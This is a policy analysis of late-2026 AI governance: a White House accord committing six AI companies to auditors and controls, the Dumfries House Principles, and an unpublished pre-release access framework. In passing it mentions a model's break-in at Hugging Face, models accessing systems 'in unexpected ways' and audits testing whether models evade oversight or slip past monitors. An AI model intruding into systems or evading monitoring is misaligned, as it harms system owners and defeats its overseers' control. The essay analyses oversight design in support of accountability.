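A company that drafts its own obligations will probably choose ones it can meet cheaply, and Meta had refused to sign the European code of practice the year before. But five rivals made the same promises on the same day, so no signatory has to worry, as it might with a promise made alone, that it will pay for an auditor while the others save the money. Anthropic cited a similar worry as a reason for dropping its promise to pause. An auditor costs far less than a pause, though, so the accord shows only that rivals will act together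 when doing so costs them little.

### Deadlines for the new year

The administration has a task force on AI, which it calls the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The task force met the six companies on 3 December, and the White House published a list of dates that evening. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, sets them out:

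| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for putting technical controls on its models |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check that it is complying |

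The first two promises are as easy to check as the Seoul promise to publish a framework. A company that has no auditor on 1 January will clearly have broken its promise.

The other three are weaker. Each company has to announce by the end of December when its controls will be ready, but it chooses that date itself. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, so all six could have different ones. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said only that each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet, so a company whose committee never meets can still say that it tried.

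According to the same White House statement, the controls are meant to make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This closely fits the break-in at Hugging Face, but not a model that teaches a customer to make a weapon, since the model need not enter any system to do so. The word "unexpected" is also awkward. OpenAI's employees had warned that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and a company that foresees an intrusion and lets the test go ahead could say that the intrusion was expected. None of the five dated promises concerns bias or the privacy of users.

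The companies will have to settle their standards before the government's AI task force is due to finish its work. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to do its work. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, one of which is "model control and accountability". The 120 days run out around 12 February, about two weeks after the companies' standards are due.

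### What the auditors might examine

Nothing in the December list fixes when the auditors must finish, as Stan points out. Nor does it tell them what to test, what counts as a pass, or who should see the results. An auditor hired "to monitor model safety" could do at least three different jobs:

| Kind of audit | What the auditor does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Of procedure | Reads records to see whether staff followed the company's rules | Rules that are too weak |
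| Of the model | Tests whether the model breaks into systems or evades oversight | Behaviour that appears only outside tests |
| Of the controls | Stages break-ins and counts how many the company's monitors catch | Attacks unlike the staged ones |

The choice would have mattered at OpenAI in July, when some monitoring programs were not connected to an internal test. An auditor who checked only procedure might have found little wrong, because OpenAI's framework did not clearly require full monitoring of such tests. Staging break-ins during the test would have been much more likely to reveal the problem.

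Even an audit of the controls needs a numerical standard. If an auditor stages 20 break-ins and the monitors catch them all, the monitors could still be missing as many as 14% of intrusions, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that they miss fewer than 1%, an auditor would need to stage about 300 break-ins without a miss. Under the published terms, a company audited either way could announce that it had passed an external audit.

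Another difficulty is that each company hires and pays its own auditor. The best evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to pay private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported an experiment there in 2013. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but independent checks found that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution.

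The White House could copy most of this by having the six companies pay into one fund and drawing the auditors by lot. But Gujarat also had a legal limit, so auditors there had to falsify a reading to please a client. An AI auditor with no limit to apply could write a favourable report without falsifying anything.

There is a case for starting audits before standards exist. Accountants audited companies' books for decades before anyone wrote modern accounting standards, and they learned what the standards should contain partly by doing the work. Illinois will not require independent audits until 2028, so outside auditors may gain a year of practice. Whether anyone else learns from that year depends on what the companies let their auditors publish, which the December list does not cover.

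### Liability as a substitute for a penalty

The accord carries no penalty, so any consequence for breaking it has to come from elsewhere. The FTC could treat a clear failure, such as hiring no auditor, as deception. A broader option is liability law, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes. It is attractive because legislators do not have to decide in advance which safeguards are good enough, and nobody has agreed on numerical standards for them.

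In 1984, Steven Shavell, a Harvard scholar of law and economics, explained when liability works better than regulation. Liability works well when the company knows more about the danger than the government does, which is plainly true of AI developers. It works badly when victims are unlikely to sue or the harm is larger than the company could pay for.

Suppose a safeguard costs $40 million and cuts the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.4%. If the accident would do $10 billion of damage, a company that has to pay for it saves an expected $60 million by installing the safeguard, so it has a reason to install it even if no official requires it. Now suppose the accident would do $1 trillion of damage and the company is worth $100 billion. The same reduction in risk is worth $6 billion to society but only $600 million to the company, which cannot lose more than it has, so the company would turn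 down a safeguard that cost $1 billion.

Compulsory insurance can sometimes close that gap, but Anthropic has told investors that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover an AI catastrophe. Liability therefore suits accidents the size of the Hugging Face break-in much better than the disasters companies wrote their safety frameworks for.

The accord could still matter in court. Judges often treat an industry's common practice as evidence of reasonable care, so a developer without an auditor might struggle to explain why it lacked something that six competitors had. But following common practice is not a complete defence. In 1932, an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although few tugs carried them at the time.

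### Ten principles at Buckingham Palace

Work on the second text, the Dumfries House Principles, began on 17 September, when King Charles brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House, a country house in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, which hosts private discussions of international affairs, then ran confidential talks through the autumn. The principles took eleven weeks, whereas the accord went from a dinner conversation to a signing ceremony in less than ten days. Officials, academics and charities were involved in the principles as well as companies, and the King said there had been some disagreement.

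The extra time and the wider group did not make the text more specific. Its headings describe AI as an "essential engine of human progress" and prudence at the frontier as "common sense". The text says that AI should serve people and the environment, improve work and education, and be safe, honest and transparent by design. It applies to the physical world as well as the digital one. People must remain accountable "where stakes are ultimate", and the text says, cautiously, that power over AI "should not be unaccountable".

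Fairness appears in the demand that people share AI's benefits and burdens fairly, which would not help an engineer check a hiring model for bias. None of the ten headings mentions privacy.

The "practical implications" under the headings go further, according to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), which draws on Politico's account. The most specific would let people take their case to a human if AI played a part in a decision with very serious consequences, for example in medicine, the courts, schools or security. Others are that children and vulnerable adults should get particular protection against manipulation by AI, and that data centres may prove unsustainable if developers build them without involving local people.

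A software team could start work on the right of appeal, which would need a way to lodge appeals, a queue, and staff who can change the result. European data protection law has required something similar since 2018, but only for decisions with serious effects that are based solely on automated processing. The Dumfries wording is broader because AI need only be involved in the decision.

The team would still have to settle whether the hospital or the developer hears an appeal when a hospital buys a diagnostic program. It would also have to settle how quickly appeals are answered, since a patient may need an answer within hours and a university applicant within weeks. It is also hard to tell whether the right is working. If staff reject 995 of 1,000 appeals, the AI may be very accurate or the staff may be approving whatever it produced. Most of these decisions would fall to hospitals, courts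 and schools, while the companies in the talks mainly sell the models.

The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes the principles as human values and limits against which people might judge their choices, and states that the aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system". In the same announcement, John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said it was up to engineers to turn the principles into practice by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, testing and monitoring the system, and being able to step in when something goes wrong. These are roughly the details a specification would have to add.

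Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about the values people want to live by, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, welcomed the principles but was less satisfied. According to Thesis9, he told the BBC that recent cyber-attacks and warnings that AI could soon undermine encryption showed that companies could not go on acting as if they alone decided what happens. He wanted governments to listen to what developers themselves say about the dangers.

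Russell objects to who is making the decisions, so more exact wording from the same talks would not answer him. His objection applies equally to an accord that one of the signatories drafted. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to get governments to decide. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that he wants world leaders to ratify an agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, although he has also said that waiting until then would be too slow.

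### Participants, not signatories

Much of the press reported that the companies had agreed to the Dumfries House Principles, including the Ghanaian newspaper the New Statesman, in *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), and Thesis9, which wrote that companies had "put their names to" the text. But Ditchley's own announcement lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon only as the employers of "participants" who contributed to the text, and names no signatory. D'Cruz (2026), in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, records that the King's Foundation, which has its headquarters at Dumfries House, thanks those who attended and contributed. Despite its headline, Faisal (2026), *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, notes that the principles carry no list of signatories.

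The closest thing to an endorsement in Ditchley's announcement is a sentence from George Osborne, who leads OpenAI's work with governments: "We welcome the Dumfries House Principles for AI". Welcoming a principle commits a company to less than signing it. If OpenAI sold a system that left patients with no human to appeal to, a journalist could embarrass the company by quoting Osborne. A regulator trying to prove deception would have much weaker evidence, because OpenAI never said it would provide an appeal.

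With the December dates included, the two texts answer the six questions as follows:

| Question | White House accord | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Six named companies | Nobody in particular |
| What must they do? | Form a team, hire an auditor, announce and adopt controls, try to convene a board committee | Offer an appeal to a person in the most consequential decisions; otherwise few definite acts |
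| When? | By 31 December and 31 January; no date for finishing the audit | No time |
| By what measure? | Whether the team, auditor and standards exist; none for how well the controls work | None |
| Who checks? | An auditor each company hires, and a committee of its own board | Nobody |
| What follows a failure? | Nothing | Nothing |

The accord is much more specific, but mostly about the steps that come before any safety work. A company could do everything it specifies by February and still have monitors that miss most intrusions.

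### An arrangement with unpublished terms

A third arrangement may be more detailed than either text, but outsiders cannot tell. An executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the American government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the order appeared the day before OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law on frontier AI.

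In October Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, published *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The article concludes that the arrangement works as a licensing system in practice, despite the order's statement that it creates no licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

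The published part answers three of the six questions in outline by saying who must act, what they must do and when. Developers of top models should give the government access before release. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so it does not show how long officials will actually have. The unpublished part could be detailed, with an exact list of tests and passing scores, or officials might decide case by case. A developer outside the arrangement cannot prepare for it, and the public cannot tell whether officials treat rival companies alike.

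The arrangement also differs from the accord and the principles because of what happened to Anthropic. Those two texts carry no penalty, while the government has already shown, using a different law, that it can take a model off the market. Companies may obey a voluntary request more readily after seeing that. If they do, the pressure is real, but outsiders cannot check whether officials apply it to the most dangerous models or to companies that have displeased them.

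This makes the independence of the government's experts important. Staff at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News. The center is supposed to be an independent division of the department, and the request raised concerns that it might not stay independent.

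Some secrecy is reasonable. If officials published their test questions on biological weapons, developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn what to ask. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish which models it examines, which office decides, how long a developer must wait and how to appeal. The US Food and Drug Administration protects drug companies' trade secrets, yet it publishes guidance on the evidence it expects and target times for its decisions.
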